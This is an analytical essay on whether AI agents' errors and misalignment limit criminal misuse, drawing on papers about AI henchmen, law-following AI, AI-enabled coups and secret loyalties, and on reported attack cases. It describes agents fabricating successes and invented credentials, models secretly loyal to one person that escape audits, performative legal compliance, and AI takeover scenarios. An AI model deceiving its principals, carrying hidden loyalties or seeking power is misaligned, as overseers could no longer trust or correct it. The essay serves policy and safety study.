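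Clustered failures reduce the benefit of retrying an attack more than the benefit of attacking many targets. An agent that misunderstands one company's server will probably misunderstand it again on a second try, but it may understand the next company's server. If the agent itself has a fault, such as always misusing a certain tool, all 30 attacks may fail for the same reason, and the 98% figure no longer holds.

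The conclusion that harm will also rise assumes that defenders improve more slowly than attackers. Suppose an agent's reliability rises from 90% to 99% per step, while defenders learn to block one in eleven of the steps it would otherwise complete. Its success rate would return to 90% per step, or 12% for a 20-step attack. The agent would make few errors of its own, and the defences would provide the protection that its errors used to provide.

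Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI agents. Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron (2025) warn in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents could add to the advantage attackers already have. They also describe how defenders might use agents to find and repair flaws continuously, perhaps before software reaches its users, but they call these predictions speculation. Karpf thinks unreliability hurts defenders more, because staff chase threats that a defensive agent has invented while real intruders go unnoticed.

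His remedy is to plant false passwords and worthless databases for attacking agents to find. A program that automatically tries every stolen password will try the planted ones too, and the first attempt will alert the defenders to the intrusion.

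## The view that obedient agents are the greater misuse risk

An agent that can complete 99% of its steps is useful to an extortionist only if it will act on her behalf. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore worry more about agents that obey malicious people than about agents that fail them. On this view, research that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful to malicious people.

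Much of that research aims at intent alignment, which means making an agent try to do what its principal wants, whatever that is. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's example of a dictator who uses perfect alignment techniques to build AI that faithfully helps him crush dissidents.

### A dilemma about general AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present the worry as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all intellectual work. Misaligned AGI might take control of the world from humanity, but aligned AGI might let whoever operates it do the same.

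Their case against misaligned AGI begins by assuming that AGI will pursue goals, partly because companies have strong incentives to build agents that do. If it is misaligned, those goals differ from the ones its designers intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so AGI would have a reason to seek them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. It would also be able to overpower humanity, which could then lose control of its future or die out.

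One objection is that a moderate amount of power often serves a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that seizing all of it takes great effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that conquest would take a vastly superior system little effort. They add that a system can always use more resources for some goals, such as maximizing pleasure, even though a limited goal like having fun tonight needs few.

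Another objection is that AGI may have no overall goal, only a collection of habits that training rewarded in particular situations. They answer that AGI will very probably be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and that a system that can plan will identify ways that power can help it. They accept that systems with limited goals, or with habits instead of plans, may be less likely to attempt a takeover.

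The case against aligned AGI is that it does what its operators want, some operators will want terrible things, and it would give them more power than any existing technology. Those operators could seize control covertly or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. These plans require alignment, because someone who cannot get AGI to follow instructions reliably cannot use it to run a dictatorship. This premise matters most to the idea that misalignment accidentally limits misuse.

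Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think alignment leads to misuse by definition, because the risk depends largely on whose goals the system shares. If it shared the goals of everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no outsiders to exploit.

How long the goals agree also matters. A system is statically aligned if its goals match its principal's now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when the principal's goals change. Suppose an extortionist switches from one target company to another. A dynamically aligned agent switches too, while one that is only statically aligned may keep attacking the first company. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more complicated plans.

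Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the system dependable enough for catastrophic misuse. Or it might let an attacker carry out the one successful operation she needs while leaving the risk of a takeover almost unchanged.

### Which techniques help malicious people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several common techniques make misuse easier in practice. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback.

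Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including malicious users, and only the harmlessness training holds those users back. They can often get around it by jailbreaking the model, and anyone able to retrain the model can cheaply overwrite its harmlessness training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. The inventors of constitutional AI warned that their method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

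In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert that pattern to change how the model behaves. The same procedure can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so only developers and people with an open-weight model can use it.

Safety researchers often aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system from outside, because the first attempt at giving a system goals may go wrong. But corrigibility also allows whoever controls the system to give it worse goals. Developers are the most direct threat because they can make such changes themselves, and a government could force them to.

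Some approaches may avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, which could block many malicious prompts without making the model easier to steer. AI control relies on monitoring and restrictions in case a model is untrustworthy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour outside risk assessments, identity checks on customers and a less intense race between developers, because these measures should reduce both risks.

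A highly capable agent might resist misuse on its own if that were one of its goals. But an agent that nobody can misuse may also be impossible to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want researchers to find out whether stable goals can prevent misuse without adding much to the risk of an AI takeover. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth pursuing even if it leads to some extra misuse.

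Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is less informative about the agents that criminals use today. A model with no training in helpfulness may respond to an extortionist's instructions by writing more instructions, which makes it useless to everyone. Today's agents already follow instructions, so the relevant question is how much danger further obedience would add. They say only that the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, in a milder form.

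### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and will break the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. A competent henchman obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal more than the crime would help, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop could expose the drugs.

In one of their fictional cases, set in 2028, a criminal gang tells an agent to find people who have just made money on cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent sees a 16-year-old boasting online that his $1,000 investment is now worth over $100,000. It identifies him from an old email address, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows. He pays $90,000, which the agent launders and passes to the gang.

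An unreliable agent could fail at any of these steps, such as by identifying the wrong boy. O'Keefe and colleagues set such failures aside because their proposal concerns future agents as competent as human experts. They expect criminals to want these agents for the same reasons businesses do, and for a few others. An AI henchman does not act on impulse, and its user may be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

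They also expect demand for "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their users. Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it committed a few minor violations. Every legal limit makes an agent less useful to some customers, so developers have a commercial reason to leave these limits out.

### When no official can refuse

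The same loyalty is more dangerous in a government. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. Civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its extent is unclear. Officials also have reason to hesitate because a court may punish them later. A leader who replaces officials with obedient AI agents no longer has to overcome the officials' consciences or their fear of punishment.

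In another of their fictional cases, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The order passes from one AI system to another, and no human officer has the chance to object.

Refusal and personal liability also protect people from minor officials. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who insulted a guard, and this permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, the prisoner would have no person to sue. The state itself may be immune, in which case the prisoner would get no compensation.

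This is the strongest evidence that imperfect loyalty can protect the public. But officials who protect people this way recognise and refuse unlawful orders while carrying out lawful ones. A misaligned agent might not make that distinction. It might ignore an order to arrest the opposition, but it might also ignore a court's order to release them.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build this selective disobedience into agents. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but will not break the law for them. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues specify that it refuses to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

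The proposal focuses mainly on core criminal and constitutional law, on basic tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence), and on agents that exercise government power. It does not require every agent to obey every law. Before deploying an agent that exercises government power, a government would have to show that the agent follows the law. Fines and lawsuits could discourage private henchmen.

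O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of the simpler remedy of banning governments from using AI agents, because citizens would miss out on more efficient services and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. A government might also abandon the ban once foreign rivals had adopted agents.

AI agents currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that telling an AI to obey the law is like telling a cow to obey it, because the law imposes duties only on persons. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties without rights.

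O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to limit agents by law rather than by moral values because law has more democratic legitimacy. A small group of developers would have to choose the values, whereas elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the legal half of this plan workable. Spanish law already lets people sue some entities that are not legal persons, such as investment funds. She is more doubtful about the technical half, because an agent that follows the letter of the law may exploit loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must judge what each law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the plan was meant to avoid.

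She also finds no technical reason to think training an agent to obey the law will be easier than training it to have good values. The agent might learn "performative compliance", obeying the law in tests and breaking it when supervision weakens.

The point about loopholes matters little for ordinary crimes such as extortion, which plainly violate both the letter and the spirit of the law. It matters more in politics, because leaders can sometimes change what the law says. A law-following agent might refuse to help a president cancel an election, then agree once a legislature the president controlled had made it legal.

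Performative compliance is a problem in both settings. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will follow the law. An extortionist could also avoid the scheme by running an open-weight model with no legal limits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing facilities, but these would not stop someone who owns enough hardware.

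### Coups and secret loyalties

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize a country. It concerns systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Someone could also give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the law and the public while working for that person.

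In their fictional example, the head of a US government AI project orders his AI workforce to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and security tests fail to detect it. The military deploys the systems in drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

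Simple versions of this already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss them. It also describes a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

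If an army's drone is secretly loyal to somebody else, it is misaligned with the army but aligned with that other person. *Secretly Loyal AIs* distinguishes secretly loyal systems from accidentally misaligned ones. A secret loyalty lets the person who planted it misuse the system, while accidental misalignment may benefit nobody. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo asked whether researchers should stop distinguishing between misuse and misalignment. The distinction is still usable here as long as it is clear whom the system is misaligned with.

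Accidental misalignment could also foil a coup leader, but this would not protect the country if the AI took power for itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a coup leader would have to trust AI to seize power. Most people would oppose the plan, so the leader could not easily use people to keep the AI in check.

Another commenter reached the uncomfortable conclusion that if a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one, it might be preferable whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeded 10%. The first commenter replied that a coup leader keeps power only if the AI obeys. If AI is that obedient, the risk of an AI takeover was probably low anyway, so the coup would have prevented little. Davidson has also argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover.

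He thinks many precautions help against both. Audits can check for hidden loyalties as well as accidental misalignment, and monitoring can reveal suspicious behaviour whatever its cause.

### AI that obeys nobody in particular

A more radical proposal is for liberal democracies to avoid building AGI that obeys any individual or group. Instead, citizens would develop AGI over generations as a shared institution with its own goals, including respect for human rights and resistance to anyone who tried to take control of it. Its role would be somewhat like that of a constitutional court, or a university whose academic freedom protects it from powerful people.

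The case for this view depends on the danger from obedient AGI lasting longer than the danger from misaligned AGI. Misalignment should become much less dangerous if researchers learn how to align AGI, but a good operator of an obedient system may still become corrupt or lose control of it to a worse one. Rules about who may use the system help only if other people can enforce them, and the operator might be too powerful for them to do so.

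However, this kind of AGI would be unaligned only in the sense that it obeyed no particular person. Its designers would still have to give it goals that suited the public, and its resistance to control could make their mistakes hard to correct. The proposal therefore resembles the broad alignment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, in which the system shares everyone's goals, and it gives no reason to welcome accidental misalignment.

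The views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting work on superhuman AI, imply that a powerful misaligned system would protect nobody, because it would harm everyone, including its operator. A terrorist whose AGI ignored him would still have released a system with all the abilities he hoped to use, and it would pursue goals that nobody chose.

This reply applies only to very capable systems. The extortionist's agent was misaligned when it invented 4,000 stolen files to look successful, but it could not have overthrown anyone. Misalignment could therefore protect people from agents that are capable enough to do serious harm on someone's orders but too weak to do worse on their own. Nobody knows how wide this range of capability is, though it may be wider for systems with limited goals if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that these are less likely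 to seek power.

### Does misalignment protect the public?

Even within that range, misalignment does not necessarily protect victims, although alignment helps malicious users. There are many ways an agent can fail to do what the extortionist wants, and several of them don't help the company, as these hypothetical agents show.

| The extortionist's agent | What she gets | What happens to the company |
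|---|---|---|
| Does what she wants | The files | She extorts it |
| Tries only to look successful | A false report | It keeps its files private, but may still pay her or hire investigators |
| Is secretly loyal to a rival gang | Nothing | The rival gang extorts it |
| Pursues the files at any cost, against her wishes | The files, and more attention than she wanted | She extorts it, and it also has to repair its systems |
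| Follows the law | A refusal | Nothing, unless she finds another agent |

Only the law-following agent fails her because of what she is trying to do to the company. The other agents help or harm the company by chance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to expect the outcome to be bad when a system is powerful. People need quite specific conditions to flourish, so most goals a misaligned system might have would be bad for them. Misalignment would be a much better safeguard if it made agents sabotage criminals and serve everyone else, and researchers can look for this pattern in experiments on misaligned models.

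The company may depend on AI agents too. If the agent that watches its network reports that all is well because such reports win approval, the extortionist could gain more from that agent's misalignment than she loses from her own agent's. Better alignment would help both the extortionist and the company, but the argument that obedience helps malicious people covers only the benefit to the extortionist.

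The extortionist can also choose her agent. If one developer's agents lie to her and another's do not, she will use the honest ones. To hinder her, misalignment would have to affect every capable agent she could get and survive her attempts to remove it. If she had an open-weight model, she could make it more obedient with the same training methods that developers use. A developer that left its agents misaligned would lose her as a customer, but its law-abiding customers would still receive false reports.

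## Cases in which the agent's errors spoiled the work

When a criminal's agent makes a mistake, the criminal may lose hours repairing its work, or the victim may lose files that a more careful agent would have left recoverable. Accounts of attacks since 2025 include both outcomes, and a few are detailed enough to show who was harmed by the mistake.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and blamed on a group it calls GTG-1002. Its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The agent, Claude Code, had to break into networks, collect data and sort it by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

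The agent frequently overstated its results, as with the useless passwords and the public information it presented as discoveries. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, explains in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that it also sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it had not. Anthropic's report does not include the logs from those moments, so the false claims could reflect either incompetence or misalignment.

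Because of these errors, the hackers had to spend time reviewing the agent's work. Klein described them answering the agent with remarks like "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* counts at least four steps at which a person checked the agent's output or sent it back to work. But the reviews were short even when the hackers were stealing data. In one theft from a company's database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

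Humans did an estimated 10 to 20% of the work. Checking the agent's output must have taken less than that, because that share also included choosing targets and deciding what to steal, which the hackers would probably have kept for themselves even with a perfect agent. The estimate seems to leave out the software they built beforehand to coordinate the agents, which Klein called the hardest part of the operation. Some of that software was meant to make sure the agent followed each step correctly, so a more reliable agent might have needed less of it. Even with this extra work, the agent saved the hackers a lot of labor. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

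As many as four of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal, and in some of them the hackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams, so the spying may have continued after the campaign ended. The agent's errors may have protected some of the other targets, but Anthropic does not attribute any failed break-in to a result the agent made up. Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the accounts after noticing their sustained activity, which would have been about as conspicuous if the agent had made nothing up.

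### The dispute over the report

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately shared the technical traces missing from its report with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped defenders, but Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that the public still did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to step in, or which tasks AI had sped up more than ordinary tools would have. Without those facts, outsiders cannot work out how much the agent's errors hindered the hackers.

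The critics had different doubts. In Information Age, the analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI would let attackers operate at a larger scale, but he wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. heise online found general agreement that AI tools make hacking simpler and faster, although they still require human expertise. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) listed the invented credentials among the agent's important limitations in a letter to Anthropic, but still called the incident "consequential for U.S. homeland security".

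Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspects the hackers wanted the world to notice. She thinks a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would have built its own model instead of using one that an American company monitors. This is conjecture, but if she is right, getting caught did them very little harm.

Most of what anyone knows about the fabrications comes from Anthropic, which made the agent. The company had an interest in presenting the attack as unprecedented, and perhaps also in reassuring people that attackers still need human help. But admitting that the agent makes up results reflects badly on Anthropic's product, so this part of its account is probably more trustworthy than its estimate of how much work the agent did.

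### A mail operation under constant repair

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of attackers' prompt logs, which coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the computers where they run. Talos gathered what it calls a significant corpus of these logs and related files from people who were writing malicious software, running criminal schemes or looking for security flaws. Such logs can be evidence against the attackers, and they also record errors that an attacker would have no reason to report. The collection probably includes few careful attackers, because it comes from people who left their files where researchers could get them.

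One operator wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The operator planned to send each address a harmless-looking notice about the privacy policy of a website called Tubely, then keep the addresses that accepted it for use in later campaigns. Many of the recipients had probably never had a Tubely account. The operator left nearly all the programming to an agent, with instructions as brief as "u do it".

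The mail system the agent built could send messages but had persistent faults. Email providers use a digital signature called DKIM to check where a message comes from, and Google's records showed the operator's mail failing this check day after day. Gmail eventually limited how much of it could get through. The system also queued far more mail than it could deliver, and a memory leak crashed the page that displayed the results. One report listed all 2,050 messages in a batch as delivered. The operator once asked the agent to reconstruct "who changed what and when". Talos found that the agent spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

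These errors mostly hurt the operator. The system was meant to produce an accurate list of working addresses, so false delivery counts spoiled the product. Gmail users presumably received fewer misleading messages, and Talos mentions no fault that made the mail worse for the people who did receive it. The errors therefore provided some accidental protection, although each message did little harm to begin with. They did not make the operator give up. The logs later show plans for a politically themed email campaign promoting a mobile game, though Talos could not confirm that anyone sent it.

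The operator's skills help explain why the errors did not end the project. Talos rates this person as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but at most an intermediate programmer. Someone who knows email can tell that a perfect delivery rate is suspicious and ask the agent to look for the fault, even if they couldn't find it in the code themselves. A criminal who can notice errors but not fix them can therefore still get plenty of use out of an unreliable agent.

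### A credential thief with faulty tools

Another operator, apparently a French speaker, used AI to build a system that collected passwords and access keys from vulnerable web servers. Cisco Talos recovered the operator's standing instructions to the agent, the code and its output, but no conversations. The code mislabelled vulnerabilities, detected them unreliably and contained features that did not work as described, but it still collected data from 54 targets.

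The tool stole from 54 of the 9,180 servers on the target list, fewer than 1%. This is a poor measure of how much the errors limited the theft, because Talos does not report how many of the servers were vulnerable in the first place. A better tool might have robbed more of them, and the operator had no easy way to tell which ones the faulty tool had missed.

The espionage group had to spend time checking for invented passwords, but these would have caused this thief little trouble because the standing instructions required the system to test login details with the services they belonged to and sort them into valid and invalid. The operator's notes list 138 sets of tested, working login details for sending mail.

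Without the conversations, nobody can tell whether the agent or the operator introduced each fault. The mail case is therefore better evidence about agents' errors, even though the credential thief did more serious harm.

### When the target pays for a failed attempt

In a third case from Cisco Talos, a Chinese-speaking operator told an agent to access video streams without an account or subscription, including footage from live surveillance cameras. The agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions and found several recordings, some of them nearly a day long. The operator then asked it to take control of a server. The agent failed and recorded the failure, so the operator did not act on a false report of success. But its attempts repeatedly produced what looked like crashes, and the server's owner may have lost service as a result. The operator lost little besides computing time.

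A Spanish-speaking operator set up another agent to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram. The agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and, according to its diary, also replaced the name of one victim's bot with a defacement label. Talos does not report whether the operator ordered the name change. If the agent did it unprompted, the change added to the victim's losses but also revealed a theft that the operator might have preferred to keep secret.

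### Novices and experts

Cisco Talos concludes that what AI can do for attackers depends largely on their existing skill. Novices produced malicious tools that technically worked, but they could do little to improve or repair them. One novice, who understood little about programming, seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted software to flood servers with traffic. The agent supplied the basic tool, but when devices failed to connect properly, the operator had to rely on the same agent for troubleshooting, and it had begun to object.

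Skilled attackers got much more from the same technology. One toolkit, Hephaestus, used more than a dozen specialised agents to run campaigns unattended over several months. Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

These findings match the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, in which beginners gained little and experienced users saved time. But the mail operator and the credential thief fit neither group. Both were better at running their schemes than at programming, and the agent made up for much of their weakness in programming despite its faults. Unreliability may stop people who know nothing about the crime they are attempting, but it is a weaker barrier to people who understand the crime and lack only programming skill.

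A novice's errors can also take up other people's time. Many software companies pay rewards for reports of security flaws, and Talos found beginners using agents to write and submit them. These reports are likely to be of little value, and the people who send them cannot answer questions about them. Some of these users may mean no harm, but the company's staff still have to read the reports, which leaves less time for real flaws.

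### Sicarii and the discarded key

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the gang using it sells the means to decrypt them. The business depends on victims believing that paying will get their files back. Two gangs that began advertising in December 2025, Sicarii and VECT, distributed ransomware whose victims cannot recover their files even if they pay.

Sicarii's ransomware encrypts files with a public key, and decrypting them requires the matching private key. A gang normally keeps the private key. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports that the security company Halcyon found that Sicarii creates a new pair of keys on the victim's computer each time it runs, encrypts the files, and then discards the private key. Neither the victim nor the gang can then decrypt the files. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser advised victims not to pay because "You won't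 get anything useful back."

It is hard to tell how much the software's fault hurt the gang. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) reports an operator's claim that the gang had three to six victims and that all had paid, one after bargaining the ransom down to about $10,000. By mid-January 2026, the gang had publicly named only one victim, a Greek manufacturer, and the operator dismissed that attack as "just a test". If the payments were real and the software already had its fault, the gang kept the money and the victims still lost their files.

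Sicarii's software also causes harm that doesn't depend on the missing key. It steals files before encrypting them, so the gang can still threaten to publish them. It then installs a script intended to wipe the victim's disks. Some victims would therefore have lost data even if the gang had kept every key.

### VECT and the missing nonces

VECT's error makes it impossible to fully recover larger files. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) explains that the current version, 2.0, correctly encrypts files of up to 128 kilobytes, which the gang can later decrypt. In a larger file, the software encrypts four separate pieces, one at the start of each quarter. Decrypting a piece requires both the gang's key and that piece's nonce, a random value that the software uses only once. VECT creates a nonce for each piece, but each new nonce overwrites the previous one, so only the fourth survives and nobody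 can decrypt the other three pieces, even with the key.

This destroys a smaller share of larger files. No piece is longer than 32 kilobytes, so the three lost pieces total at most 96 kilobytes, and VECT leaves everything outside the four pieces unencrypted. A file just over the limit loses about three quarters of its contents, a 1-megabyte file about 9%, and a 10-megabyte file less than 1%. *Severe technical flaw discovered in VECT 2.0 ransomware makes decryption impossible*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, gives the recoverable share as about 25%, which is right only for the smallest affected files.

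Check Point Research nonetheless describes all these files as permanently destroyed. That may often be true in practice, because the lost pieces include the beginning of the file, where many formats store information needed to open the rest. Specialists might still salvage useful parts of some large files.

A victim could easily miss the fault until after paying. VECT's ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as a sample. Files of up to 128 kilobytes decrypt correctly, so the victim could get the sample back intact and decide to pay. The fault would appear only when the victim tried to restore a larger file, such as a database or a backup.

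The VECT gang has probably lost some business. According to Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, VECT claimed to have attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months, but its website listed only two victims. After the security company Jumpsec described the flaw in April 2026, VECT denied that the flaw existed. TeamPCP, a hacking group that had announced a partnership with VECT, then said it had never used VECT's encryption software and had its own. Sophos counts at least one confirmed VECT attack that used passwords TeamPCP had stolen.

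Check Point Research found the problem in every publicly available version, including one older than VECT 2.0, even though decrypting a single large file would have revealed it. Attackers evidently do not always run easy, free checks. One reason may be that a ransomware gang gets paid before its decryption has to work, so it has much less incentive to test decryption than a thief has to test stolen passwords he plans to use.

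### Did AI write the faulty code?

The evidence that AI caused either error is weak. Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, and says only that the tools could have contributed to the mistake. The operator who spoke to Check Point Research said that AI tools had helped build the gang's website, which is separate from the ransomware.

The evidence that AI helped write VECT is that its list of countries to spare includes Ukraine, which most gangs had removed from their lists after Russia's invasion in 2022. Check Point Research suggests that VECT's developers either got the code from a model trained on older examples or reused old code themselves. The software has many other mistakes, such as speed settings that have no effect and text obfuscation that cancels itself out. These make the developers look inexperienced, but inexperienced people made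 similar mistakes long before they had AI to help them.

In the JadePuffer attack, which Sysdig documented, an agent never saved the decryption key. This case is stronger evidence because the agent carried out the attack itself, although CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026) notes that human hackers helped prepare it. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports that the attacker launched a second campaign within weeks. It used software built to destroy AI model files, so losing a key would not have hindered it.

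### Who pays for a lost key

Bad encryption can also help the victim. Gdanski and Kessem, in *From thanos to prometheus*, describe ransomware called Prometheus whose encryption was so flawed that IBM's researchers could build their own decryption tool, and IBM's customers recovered their files without the gang's key. The errors in Prometheus and Sicarii both left the gangs with nothing worth selling, but only Prometheus's victims could get their files back. An agent that writes faulty encryption could make either kind of error.

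A hypothetical example shows how much an error like Sicarii's would have to discourage attackers before the public benefited overall. Suppose a company without backups has files worth $50,000, and a gang demands $10,000 to decrypt them. Apart from the cost of the interruption, the company's losses depend on whether the software works and whether the company knows about the fault.

| The ransomware | What the company does | What the gang gains | What the company loses |
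|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Pays and recovers its files | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cannot decrypt, and the company does not know | Pays and recovers nothing | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Cannot decrypt, and the company knows | Refuses to pay | Nothing | $50,000 |

Publicity about the fault protects the company's money and deprives the gang of income. But each attack still does five times as much harm as it would with working ransomware, so total harm falls only if the number of attacks drops by more than 80%. In general, if the ransom is *R* and the files are worth *D*, attacks by the gang and its customers must fall below a fraction *R*/*D* of their previous number. A gang with no income might well stop, but it could also repair its software or switch to another gang's. Check Point Research warns that VECT could correct its flaws in a future version and already has the means to distribute it.

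Victims with good backups lose much less in all three situations, and the error makes little difference to them. The error does the most damage to organisations that could not have recovered without the gang's help.

There is no sign that broken software has slowed the ransomware trade as a whole. Check Point Research reported in November 2026 that ransomware reached record levels in the third quarter. That total does not show how many attacks there would have been if every gang's software had worked, but most of the trade evidently does not depend on Sicarii or VECT.

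### The four effects

The table sorts these cases by what the failure did to the attack. Some belong in more than one row.

| Effect | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attack stops | The attempt to take over the video server, after the operator already had the recordings |
| The attack costs more | The espionage campaign (human review), the mail operation (repairs and Gmail's limits), the credential thief (probably some missed targets), VECT (lost business, if victims hear of the flaw) |
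| The attacker loses cover | Possibly the Telegram defacement |
| The harm changes or grows | Sicarii, VECT and JadePuffer (files nobody can decrypt), the video server (apparent crashes), possibly the Telegram defacement |

The first row is probably missing cases, because reports like these undercount the attacks that an agent's incompetence prevented altogether. When an attack fails at the outset, the target has little to report, researchers have little to find, and a criminal who gives up has no reason to publicise the failure.

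The ransomware cases are the worst for victims because their files are already encrypted by the time anyone discovers that the key is missing. The gang can replace its faulty software with a working version, but this will not recover earlier victims' files.

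## Cases in which the agent's records exposed its user

An agent can do exactly what a criminal asks and still get the criminal caught, because it keeps a record of its work. Since late 2025, investigators have uncovered several AI-run attacks by finding such records, often on servers that anyone could browse. Most of the agents in these attacks seem to have worked largely as their users intended.

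### What an agent leaves behind

A coding agent usually carries out commands on the user's computer or server, while the model that decides what to do runs on its developer's machines. Records can build up in both places.

Intrinsec, a cybersecurity company, has listed what OpenAI's agent Codex stores on a user's computer. One file records each prompt and when the user typed it. Others, sorted by date, hold the full history of each session, and another holds the access keys for the user's account. Claude Code keeps similar logs. *Lab Notes* (2026), a guide for people who investigate break-ins, advises collecting them along with the command histories that computers have long stored.

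An agent's log can reveal more about why somebody did something than a list of typed commands can, because it contains the user's instructions and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The agent may also write notes for later sessions and reports for its user.

The model's provider receives much of what is in the agent's records, so Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign without finding an open server. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids sending this material to a provider, but the agent may still keep local records.

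An agent's records can also endanger honest users. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) presents a tool that finds the coding agents active on a computer and identifies which are most likely to hold information useful to an intruder. Defenders can also use it to find what they have left exposed.

### The attacker who edited his résumé

The most detailed public case comes from the security research group OALABS. Its *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) reconstructs a series of break-ins from the attacker's agent logs.

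A software developer used Claude on a rented server, mostly to design websites. On February 2, 2026, the attacker broke into that server. Two weeks later, he copied the developer's whole Claude installation to a server he controlled and began using it. The copy included the developer's old sessions, so the logs contain the developer's work followed by the attacker's. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's files included other stolen Claude installations, which suggests that this was his usual method.

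The attacker later put the agents on another server he had broken into and launched further attacks from there. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder before cleaning the machine, and gave the folder to OALABS. It held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex, so many that OALABS had Claude write a program to help analyse them.

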